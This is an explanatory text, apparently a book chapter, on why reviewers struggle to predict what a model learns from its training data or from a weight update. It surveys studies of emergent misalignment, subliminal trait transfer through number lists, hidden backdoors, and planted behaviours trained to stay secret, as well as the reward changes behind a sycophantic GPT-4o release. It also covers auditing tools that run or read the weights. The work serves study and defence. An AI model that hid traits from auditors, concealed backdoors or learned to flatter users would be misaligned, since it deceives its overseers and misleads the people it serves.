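The adapter in the brief-answers example was trained on 100 questions with short answers. A reviewer could read all 12,000 words of that file in about an hour without knowing any programming. Most training sets, however, are far too long to read, and even someone who reads every word can't tell from the text what a model will learn from it.

### Too much to read

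Reviewers of a large dataset can read only a sample. If a share p of the documents is faulty and a reviewer reads n documents chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty document is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each document is sound with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer misses the problem only if all n documents are sound.

As with test replies to a new prompt, reading a few hundred documents is usually enough to find a fault that affects one in 100. Sampling fails for rare faults. If 250 documents out of 260 million are faulty, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at one minute each, about a month of full-time work, has a 1% chance of finding a faulty one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to read about 3 ÷ p documents, where p is the fraction that are faulty. In this case, that is about 3.1 million documents, or roughly 26 years of work.

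Faults this rare can still matter. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a faulty document on sight. A reviewer who overlooks half of the faulty documents has to read twice as many documents in total. A text search covers the whole dataset, and auditors have used one to uncover a planted trait, but someone has to guess which words to search for.

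Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. The main experiments below used 5,400 programming examples and 10,000 lists of numbers. A determined team could read all of these but would still have trouble predicting the result.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. A reviewer who understood the code could have predicted that the model would write insecure programs. But the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming also expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

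The effect was smaller than the best-known examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour, and 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so they could subtract the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. In the completion from the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure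 code described hunting the person down with a gun.

Emergent misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run but not the other. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and found that the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

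These results make training data harder to review, even if they make the phenomenon less alarming. The same file can make one model threaten people and leave another almost unchanged, and the outcome can also depend on the random seed or the number of training steps. A reviewer can't find any of these factors in the data.

Overtraining also explains the results for code better than those for other subjects. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same measure, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of task performance. A reviewer might have predicted this, since advice that endangers patients is already close to what the test measures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial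 data also raised its rate of misaligned answers, from zero to 40.7%.

A model can also pass a test after training despite having learned the behaviour. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like its fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three countermeasures that developers use in practice. These reduced the misalignment, but what remained appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

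### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

A reviewer of insecure code can at least see that something is wrong with it. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described data in which a reader sees nothing wrong at all. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
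2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model, which never sees the teacher's system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings and collecting 100 answers to each.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after. The training file contained only lines such as "412, 533, 654".

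Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models that had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs will move partly in the direction the teacher moved. If a shared starting point were necessary, developers could prevent this simply by generating their training data with an unrelated model.

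### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a quirk of LoRA training. They trained students with adapters of different ranks, and the transfer was strongest at middle ranks. Wolves made up 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. The student trained and tested with the same standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. When they trained and tested a student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on a trait.

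Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the comparison across ranks was unfair because Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every adapter, although the best learning rate depends on the rank. When Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, low-rank adapters acquired the trait from 10,000 examples, while high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples, adapters of every rank acquired the trait, and its strength under full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. Feng excluded models that had started to write nonsense, so damaged models do not explain the results.

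Feng's experiments are preliminary, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports the effect under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. The claim that LoRA is necessary therefore looks wrong. Feng's results do not affect the finding about system prompts, so reviewers who test a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training may miss a trait it has learned.

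A test can also miss the trait because it counts only the words a model produces. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never named a cat during the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose steadily. A reviewer who could read that probability would have noticed the change much earlier.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a teacher and student need to share a starting point. They fine-tuned small teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured the probability each student assigned to the animal's name. As controls, they trained other students on numbers from teachers with no such preference. The table gives the share of students that scored higher than every control, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

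| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. Using an unrelated teacher is therefore a partial safeguard. The typical gain was small, but one student in the second row gained 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a developer might reject such a model. The study covers only small models and harmless preferences, mainly for animals.

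The numbers contain a trace of the preference that a reader can't see. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A program could detect that the frequencies had shifted, but the reviewer still couldn't tell that the shift meant "elephant".

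In some forms of training, the student model writes the text and the teacher model supplies the probability it would give to each possible next token, so reviewers have no teacher-written text to read. Tang and colleagues removed all mention of an animal from the students' text, and the teacher's preference for that animal still passed on. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. When the researchers removed animal names from the teacher's probabilities, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero when teacher and student were the same model. A complete record of this kind of training would need to include those probabilities as well as the text.

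### A few lines of scoring code

A change to a reward signal can be even shorter than a change to a prompt. For the brief assistant, the developer might add this:

```
+ extra = max(0, len(reply.split()) - 100)
+ score = correct - 0.01 * extra
```

Here `correct` is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each word over 100 subtracts 0.01 points. A right answer of 150 words scores 0.5. A careful reviewer who tries a few more cases can find that a right answer of 220 words scores −0.2, which is lower than the 0 for a one-word wrong answer. If some questions need 220 words, training will favor short wrong answers to them over right ones.

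The reviewer can't calculate how the model will respond to a change to the scoring rule. The model may learn to compress its explanations, leave out warnings that the rule doesn't check, or give up on hard questions. The outcome depends on which of these behaviors happen to occur during training, and how often.

Real systems combine several reward signals, which makes it harder to predict the effect of changing one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on a main quality measure and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the system multiplies user approval by 0.2 and adds it to the quality score, the honest reply wins by 0.82 to 0.78. Raising that weight to 0.5, which would appear in the diff as a change to one number, makes the flattering reply win by 1.05 to 1.00.

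### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, 2025, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI published a longer account three days later.

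OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update discussed there included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

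The signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. A reviewer who read the change might have worried that people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, but could not have told from the code how far this would shift the model.

In OpenAI's tests of the finished model, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

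The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was especially misleading because, like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers relied on different evidence, which is a good reason to take their doubts seriously even when they can't quantify them.

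OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. To separate the effects of the changes properly, it would have had to train more versions of the model, leaving out some of the changes, which costs far more than reversing prompt edits. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that software for comparing models might have flagged the sycophancy before release, but acknowledges that its method does not determine where a behaviour comes from.

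### How OpenAI traced goblins to a reward

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff noticed this while looking into complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but it did not seem serious. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

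This time the staff looked at where the word appeared. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, one of several on offer, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

Next, OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The published part of the personality's system prompt asked for playful language but did not mention creatures.

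The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It believes that the reward encouraged the habit and unintentionally started a small improvement loop, in which the model's outputs carried the habit into later training data and the next round of training strengthened it.

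OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins.

The investigation succeeded partly because "goblin" is a rare and distinctive word that a program can count, whereas sycophancy has no such word. OpenAI still needed several months and more than one model release to find the cause, even though it had access to the rewards, training outputs and usage records, which an outside reviewer would not have.

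### Tools that connect data to behaviour

Researchers have built several kinds of software to predict what a model will learn from its data or to find the training examples behind something it has already learned.

Influence functions do the second of these without retraining the model. They use gradients, which record how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of a piece of text. If g(answer) is the gradient for an answer the model gave and g(example) is the gradient for one training example, then:

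influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

H describes how sharply the training error curves around the final weights. A large positive result means that giving the example more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 quintillion entries, so software has to approximate it. The reviewer gets a ranked list of training examples. This could be useful when an assistant repeats a false claim, since the claim may appear in the examples at the top of the list. It would be less useful for a student model that acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, because the examples at the top would also be numbers.

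A second method scores data for a suspected trait before training. It applies to pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, the "chosen" answer, and the other as worse. Aden-Ali and colleagues measure how far a system prompt that describes the trait shifts a model towards the chosen answer:

score = log(chosen ÷ rejected, with the prompt) − log(chosen ÷ rejected, without it)

"Chosen" and "rejected" here are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Suppose the chosen answer is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, but four times as likely when a prompt tells the model that it loves owls. The score is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Feng scored a large collection of ordinary pairs this way and trained a small model on the top 5%. That model came to favour owls even though it was never given the prompt.

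The score can therefore pick out data that carries a trait, even when the text looks unrelated to it. But Feng used the score to build such a dataset and did not test how reliably it would detect one built by someone else. A reviewer would also need to have the trait in mind (owls, in this case) before calculating the score, and would have to repeat the calculation for every other trait that might matter.

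Other methods use activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. Researchers can average the activations for text that shows a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average for text that does not. The result is a direction associated with the trait. They can then estimate how strongly a training example expresses the trait by projecting the example's activations onto this direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Training on a dataset with a high average estimate might strengthen the trait in the model.

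*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Tang and colleagues had a less encouraging result with directions taken from teacher models. How well a direction could induce the preference in the student was closely related to how much of the preference passed on through the numbers. But the researchers could no longer detect this relationship once they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference, which is easier to measure.

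Even the teacher's own preference doesn't fully predict what its students will learn. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal using invented documents. Moving the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about equally biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference. A reviewer judging data written by a model may therefore also need to know what that model was trained on.

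Software can also summarise how two datasets differ. A language model reads samples from both, proposes differences such as "the new answers are shorter", and checks each proposal on further samples. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins was simpler because the staff already knew which difference they cared about. A summary of the brief-answers data would probably mention length. A summary of the number lists could show at most that some numbers had become more common.

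Even with these tools, developers still have to train the model and see what happens. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that researchers still can't reliably predict which subliminal traits a training process will pass on, and that they must already know the trait to counter it effectively. Testing the data on a small model first can give false reassurance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, no open model with fewer than 200 billion parameters became misaligned from insecure code in both runs, so developers who tested only a small model could easily have approved data that made the largest one threaten people.

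## Reading a weight update from its numbers

Adding a weight delta to the old checkpoint reproduces the new model exactly, so the delta is as complete a record of the change as a text diff, though far harder to understand.

Suppose one entry in the delta is +0.0031, in row 812 and column 2,077 of a matrix in the model's twentieth layer. The change makes activation 2,077 add slightly more to activation 812. Usually neither activation stands for anything a person could name, and the effect on the model's answers depends on millions of other weights. A reviewer also can't search a checkpoint for a name like `LIMIT`, which appears in the code version of the brief-answers example.

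A reviewer can see from the delta which layers changed and by how much, and whether a layer the developer meant to freeze stayed the same. These checks can catch a mistake in the training procedure, but they don't show whether the assistant now leaves out warnings.

### Different files, same update

A LoRA adapter stores the change to each weight matrix in a compressed form:

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

ΔW is the change to the matrix, r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the update. If the original matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so the file stores 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

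The individual numbers in B and A mean even less than those in ΔW, because many different pairs give the same product. Here are two rank-1 examples:

```
B = [2]    A = [3  1]    BA = [ 6  2]
    [4]                       [12  4]

B = [1]    A = [6  2]    BA = [ 6  2]
    [2]                       [12  4]
```

Every number in B and A differs between the two pairs, yet they change the model in exactly the same way. In general, if R is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then:

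BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

R and R⁻¹ cancel out when an adapter's two matrices are multiplied, so two adapter files could differ in every number even though the models behave identically. A reviewer therefore has to compare the products of the matrices rather than the individual numbers in the files.

The same ambiguity can make software's predictions less accurate. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to predict an adapter's score on a set of science questions from its weights, without running it. Predictions from three networks that read B and A directly correlated with the true scores at 0.72 to 0.92. The paper's own method, which first converts every adapter to a standard form, reached 0.99.

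### The main directions of an update

W2T gets its standard form from singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The part takes the component of the layer's input activations h along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that much of u to the layer's output. The matrix in the example above has only one part, with v = (3, 1)/√10, u = (1, 2)/√5 and σ = √200, or about 14.1. Both pairs of B and A give the same v, u and σ, except that u and v may both change sign.

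SVD splits the update to each block of weights into parts ranked by size, but it doesn't show what each part does. A rank-16 adapter on 252 blocks has up to 4,032 parts, and each part's directions are lists of thousands of numbers.

Software can attach some labels if it has been trained on enough similar adapters. Han and colleagues found that W2T predicted test scores very accurately but was less reliable at predicting which attributes were present in an adapter's training data. Given one adapter trained on data with an attribute and one trained on data without it, W2T would rank the first higher about 90% of the time for facial features, 74% for bird traits and only 61% for emotions in text, where guessing would give 50%.

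*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a different use of SVD, called SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest part of the update to each matrix. The auditor then questions the model with this reduced update applied. The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 planted-behaviour models, which their makers gave a known trait and then trained not to admit it.

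In many of these updates, one part is much stronger than the others. The researchers suspected that it carries the planted behaviour and that weaker parts carry the secrecy, but they have not confirmed this. They gave the reduced model's answers to an investigator model, which had ten guesses at the behaviour. At least one guess was right 85% to 98% of the time for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For models that learned it from example conversations, the rate was 18% to 38%, no better than ordinary questioning.

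The secrecy training may explain much of this gap. Before it, models trained on descriptions of their behaviour admitted to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations. Removing the secrecy can't make a model describe a habit it couldn't describe before the secrecy training.

The method also works best when there is only one behaviour to find. On a model with 52 planted habits, keeping one part of each update revealed none, while keeping two or three parts revealed three habits. An auditor of a real update would not know in advance how many parts to keep.

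### Turning an adapter back into a document

Skill documents allow an unusually direct comparison between text and weights, because the same instructions can exist in both forms. Swadha and colleagues tried to reconstruct the documents from their adapters. They listed the key instructions in each of 37 documents, then had a judge model check how many appeared in the reconstruction. Each instruction counted as one if fully present and as half if partly present.

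Adapters for different skills were very similar. The average cosine between them was 0.88, where 1 means two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the average adapter from each one left only 11.6% of the total squared size.

That small remainder identifies the skill well. The researchers passed its main directions through the model's output layer, which normally turns activations into scores for words. Of the 40 highest-scoring words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. A trained search program matched all 37 adapters to the right document from among 237 candidates. A reviewer could use such a program to check whether an adapter contains the skill named on its label.

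However, a reviewer who knows that an adapter concerns code review still doesn't know which rules it contains. To recover those, Swadha and colleagues trained an encoder to convert all the numbers in an adapter into an input for a writer model. They then measured how much this input helped the writer predict the original document:

gain in bits = log₂ P(document, right adapter) − log₂ P(document, wrong adapter)

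P is the probability the writer assigns to the document. For a 1,000-token document, the gain was about one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. By the same formula, the largest gain among the five encoders tested was about nine bits. Identifying one of the 11,000 training skills by name would take 13.4 bits.

The table compares this approach with the others. Seven of the 37 skills had near-copies in the training documents, so the last column leaves out those seven.

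| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With another skill's adapter | Without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most similar known document | No | 26.9% | – | 15.3% |
| Writer with keywords from the weights | No | 16.1% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Writer with keywords and similar instructions | No | 22.3% | 1.6% | 20.4% |
| Writer with encoder, smaller version | No | 22.7% | 22.5% | 18.2% |
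| Writer with encoder, larger version | No | 20.9% | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| Writer attached to the adapted model | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% | 37.3% |
| The same, with keywords and similar instructions | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39.9% |

The smaller encoder version recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with a wrong one, so it was writing plausible general advice that did not depend on the adapter. The output of the writer given keywords and similar instructions did depend on the adapter. This writer recovered less than a simple search for a similar document, but much of the search's score came from the near-copies. Without them, the writer was about five percentage points ahead, which is a small lead because the researchers treat differences below four points as noise.

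Running the adapter worked much better. Swadha and colleagues attached it to its base model and trained a small second adapter to make the combined model write out the document. The model's output recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, but 39% of that output had no support in the original.

The results come from a preprint by one company, QpiAI, and no person checked the judge model's scores. When a second judge model rated the same instructions, the two agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts, and the second scored every method 7 to 21 points higher. Both scored the methods that run the adapter well above the others, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

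### Why running works better than reading

An adapter affects a model only when the model multiplies the adapter's weights by activations. Software that reads the weights without running them has to work out, layer by layer, what those multiplications would produce.

An experiment on tiny networks shows how hard it is to interpret weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict another network's output from that network's weights. The language model learned to do a single multiplication of weights by activations. But when it had to work through a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which a program could match without looking at that block's weights. It reached 99% only when ordinary code handled the steps between multiplications.

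Kabra and colleagues then trained a model to answer questions about harmless oddities in a network's weights, and tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. It had seen no backdoors in training. Given one clean network and one with a standard backdoor, it would rate the second more suspicious 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to avoid detection, this rate fell to 81%. When set to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks.

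These networks had about 2,000 parameters each, so an 8-billion-parameter model is about four million times larger. Kabra and colleagues call scaling up the main open challenge. Their detector responds to statistical traces of a backdoor but does not show what the backdoor does.

### Adapters trained only on behaviour

The adapters in the comparison of writers came from a program that compiles documents into weights, and most of the methods read adapters whose training had stored the text. Swadha and colleagues also made adapters for 41 skills from a public benchmark. Their writers recovered 90% to 93% of the prose from a rank-64 adapter trained to recite its document, but 1% to 2% when the adapter was trained only on answers that the document had influenced.

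Attached to the base model, these behavioural adapters still restored 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original documents gave on a set of tasks. The writers were trained only on adapters with stored text, which may explain part of the failure. But in a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered only about 7%.

For these adapters, the researchers tried an agent that could run the base model and the adapted model side by side and write a document describing how they differed. The main test was a text-based household game, in which a player might have to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf. The base model won 25% of games on its own and 58% with the agent's document. The adapted model won 81%.

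This result does not prove that the agent learned the documents' contents from the adapter, because a capable model can work out sensible household tactics for itself. An agent that studied an unrelated adapter also wrote documents that raised the win rate to 52%. In a longer procedure, where a stronger writer received feedback on wins, documents written with no adapter did about as well as those written with one.

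The adapter mattered more when nobody could have guessed its behaviour. The researchers trained one adapter to type "inventory" just before the winning move and another to type "look" after first picking something up. The agent wrote the correct rule in its documents in 10 of 12 sessions and never wrote the wrong one. A reviewer looking for an unwanted habit is likely to be interested in odd rules like these.

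The weights alone did not reveal the rule. When the researchers turned the main directions of the update into words, "inventory" ranked first, but it also ranked first for an adapter that had not learned the rule. The word distinguished the adapter with the rule only in the activations of the running models. At one layer it ranked first for that adapter and 447th and 5,113th for the two others, but the researchers picked that layer after seeing the results.

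### Software trained to read many adapters

More recent software can extract more information from the weights alone. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To produce enough training data, the researchers trained adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained the models to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters increased, up to 100,000.

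The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at identifying the subjects that trigger a backdoor. The readers could also detect subtle changes, such as those from subliminal learning. But they sometimes describe behaviours that don't exist. They also report only the most noticeable changes, so they are less useful for updates that alter many things at once.

*LoRAcle*, a published reader from this line of work, passed the test that the encoders in the skill experiment failed. It predicted descriptions of a fine-tuned model best when given that model's weights, less well when given random numbers, and worst when given the weights of a different fine-tuned model. Its makers used about 13,400 fine-tuned models, not many more than the 11,000 skills Swadha and colleagues used. The one-bit result therefore probably reflects the encoders and the task of writing a whole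 document, not a general limit on what software can read from weights.

Small technical choices can decide whether such a reader works at all. The model card for another version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reports that an early attempt scored 0% on AuditBench. It attributes the failure to the α/r factor in the LoRA formula, which made the sizes of the directions vary 32-fold between adapters of different rank. After a switch to α/√r, the score peaked at 48.2%, counting a case as a success if at least one of six answers was correct. According to the card, scoring answers against looser descriptions of the planted behaviours would multiply the score by roughly 1.3 to 2.5.

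### Models that describe their own updates

Goel and colleagues trained models to describe their own weight changes, using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a model, giving each one a known change.
2. Pair each copy with a question, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and the correct answer.
3. Train a single extra adapter that makes every copy give its own correct answer when attached.
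4. Attach this adapter to a copy it has never been trained with, and ask the question.

Training adjusts the extra adapter, D, to reduce this loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + D)

Mᵢ is one of the n fine-tuned copies, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss falls as the correct answers become more probable. D is the same for every copy, so it can't just store one answer.

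In the main experiment, the researchers created 4,760 rank-1 updates, each with its own hidden topic. One made the model bring up American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the extra adapter on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the average for a 4-billion-parameter model was 4.76. Asking the updated model directly, without the extra adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

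The method found the topics without being given the codes, but it couldn't report them. The researchers trained a version to name the three digits in each code, and it failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that a model can recognise a code without an easy way to work backwards to it, much as a program can check a password when it stores only a scrambled version.

Extra adapters trained on one type of change also failed to carry over to another. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned invented news events, while one trained on news events scored 4.22 on those models but only 1.22 on hidden topics. A reviewer would need to know what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter.

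In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that the extra adapter quickly memorises the models it trains on. Its performance on new models peaked early in training and then fell slightly. They created more varied examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

Boëlle and colleagues also tested their method on models fine-tuned for language tasks, such as translation from Gujarati to Marathi. For rank-1 updates, the average grade rose from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. The test models were new, but the description of every test task had appeared in training, so these grades measure only how well the adapter recognises familiar tasks.

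Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the method generalize more widely by training on 682 models with eight types of behaviour. Their adapter produced correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. On a model with 52 planted habits that all served to raise its score from a reward model, the adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never their shared purpose.

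The adapter also produces many false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models with no specially trained behaviour, it tended to report behaviours from its own training set. A reviewer therefore has to test the model for a reported behaviour before believing the report.

All these methods run the updated model with the extra adapter attached, so they do not strictly read the update from its numbers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter learns to interpret the weight change or the activations it produces.

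### An update of 13 numbers

Even a very small weight update can be hard to read, so the number of weights isn't the only difficulty. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. At two bytes each, the numbers take up 26 bytes, less than the sentence limiting the brief assistant's answers to 100 words.

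A person can read 13 numbers in a few seconds, but they mean nothing by themselves. The method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix as follows:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Only the v values are trained. U, Σ and V come from an SVD of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed matrix of random numbers. To keep the total so low, many weight matrices share the same v values. Raising one v value strengthens a random mixture of the model's existing directions in every matrix that shares it. The reviewer would need the original model and the random matrices just to calculate the update, and would still have to find out what it does.

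An update this small can have this effect because the model already has most of the ability it needs. Morris and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning mostly strengthened abilities that a model already had. They also argue that a reward carries little information, so a small update can hold it, while example answers contain many irrelevant details that the model is also trained to reproduce. Training the same 13 numbers on example answers reached only 83%.

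Part of the larger gain may come from the way the first test was set up. In another set of results in the same paper, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on these problems, and a 13-number update raises this to 91.8%. However, the average score over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%.

A simple update can be easier to label if the reviewer runs it. In a rank-1 adapter, the update to each matrix has only one input direction, so each token produces one number per matrix, and researchers can look for the text that produces the largest values. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) presents some directions from an adapter for reasoning, and describes these examples as cherry-picked. One responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents in maths, and a third to position numbers in the names of molecules. The researchers labelled each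 direction from the text that activated it most strongly, which they could find only by running the model.

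## Comparing a model before and after an update

A programmer reviewing a 50-line change to a million-line program reads those 50 lines in a diff and relies on earlier reviews for the rest. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have promoted the same approach for models, which they call model diffing. Reviewers start from a version people already trust and look for what differs in the new one.

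Nobody can read a weight delta the way a programmer reads 50 changed lines of code, so most model diffing compares what the two versions compute or write when given the same input. This comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the old assistant in the brief-answers example already left out safety warnings as often as the new one does, the comparison will show no difference in how often they are missing.

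Some methods compare the activations inside the two models, which requires access to their weights. Others compare logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The methods that need the least access compare finished answers, which any customer can collect.

### One dictionary for two models

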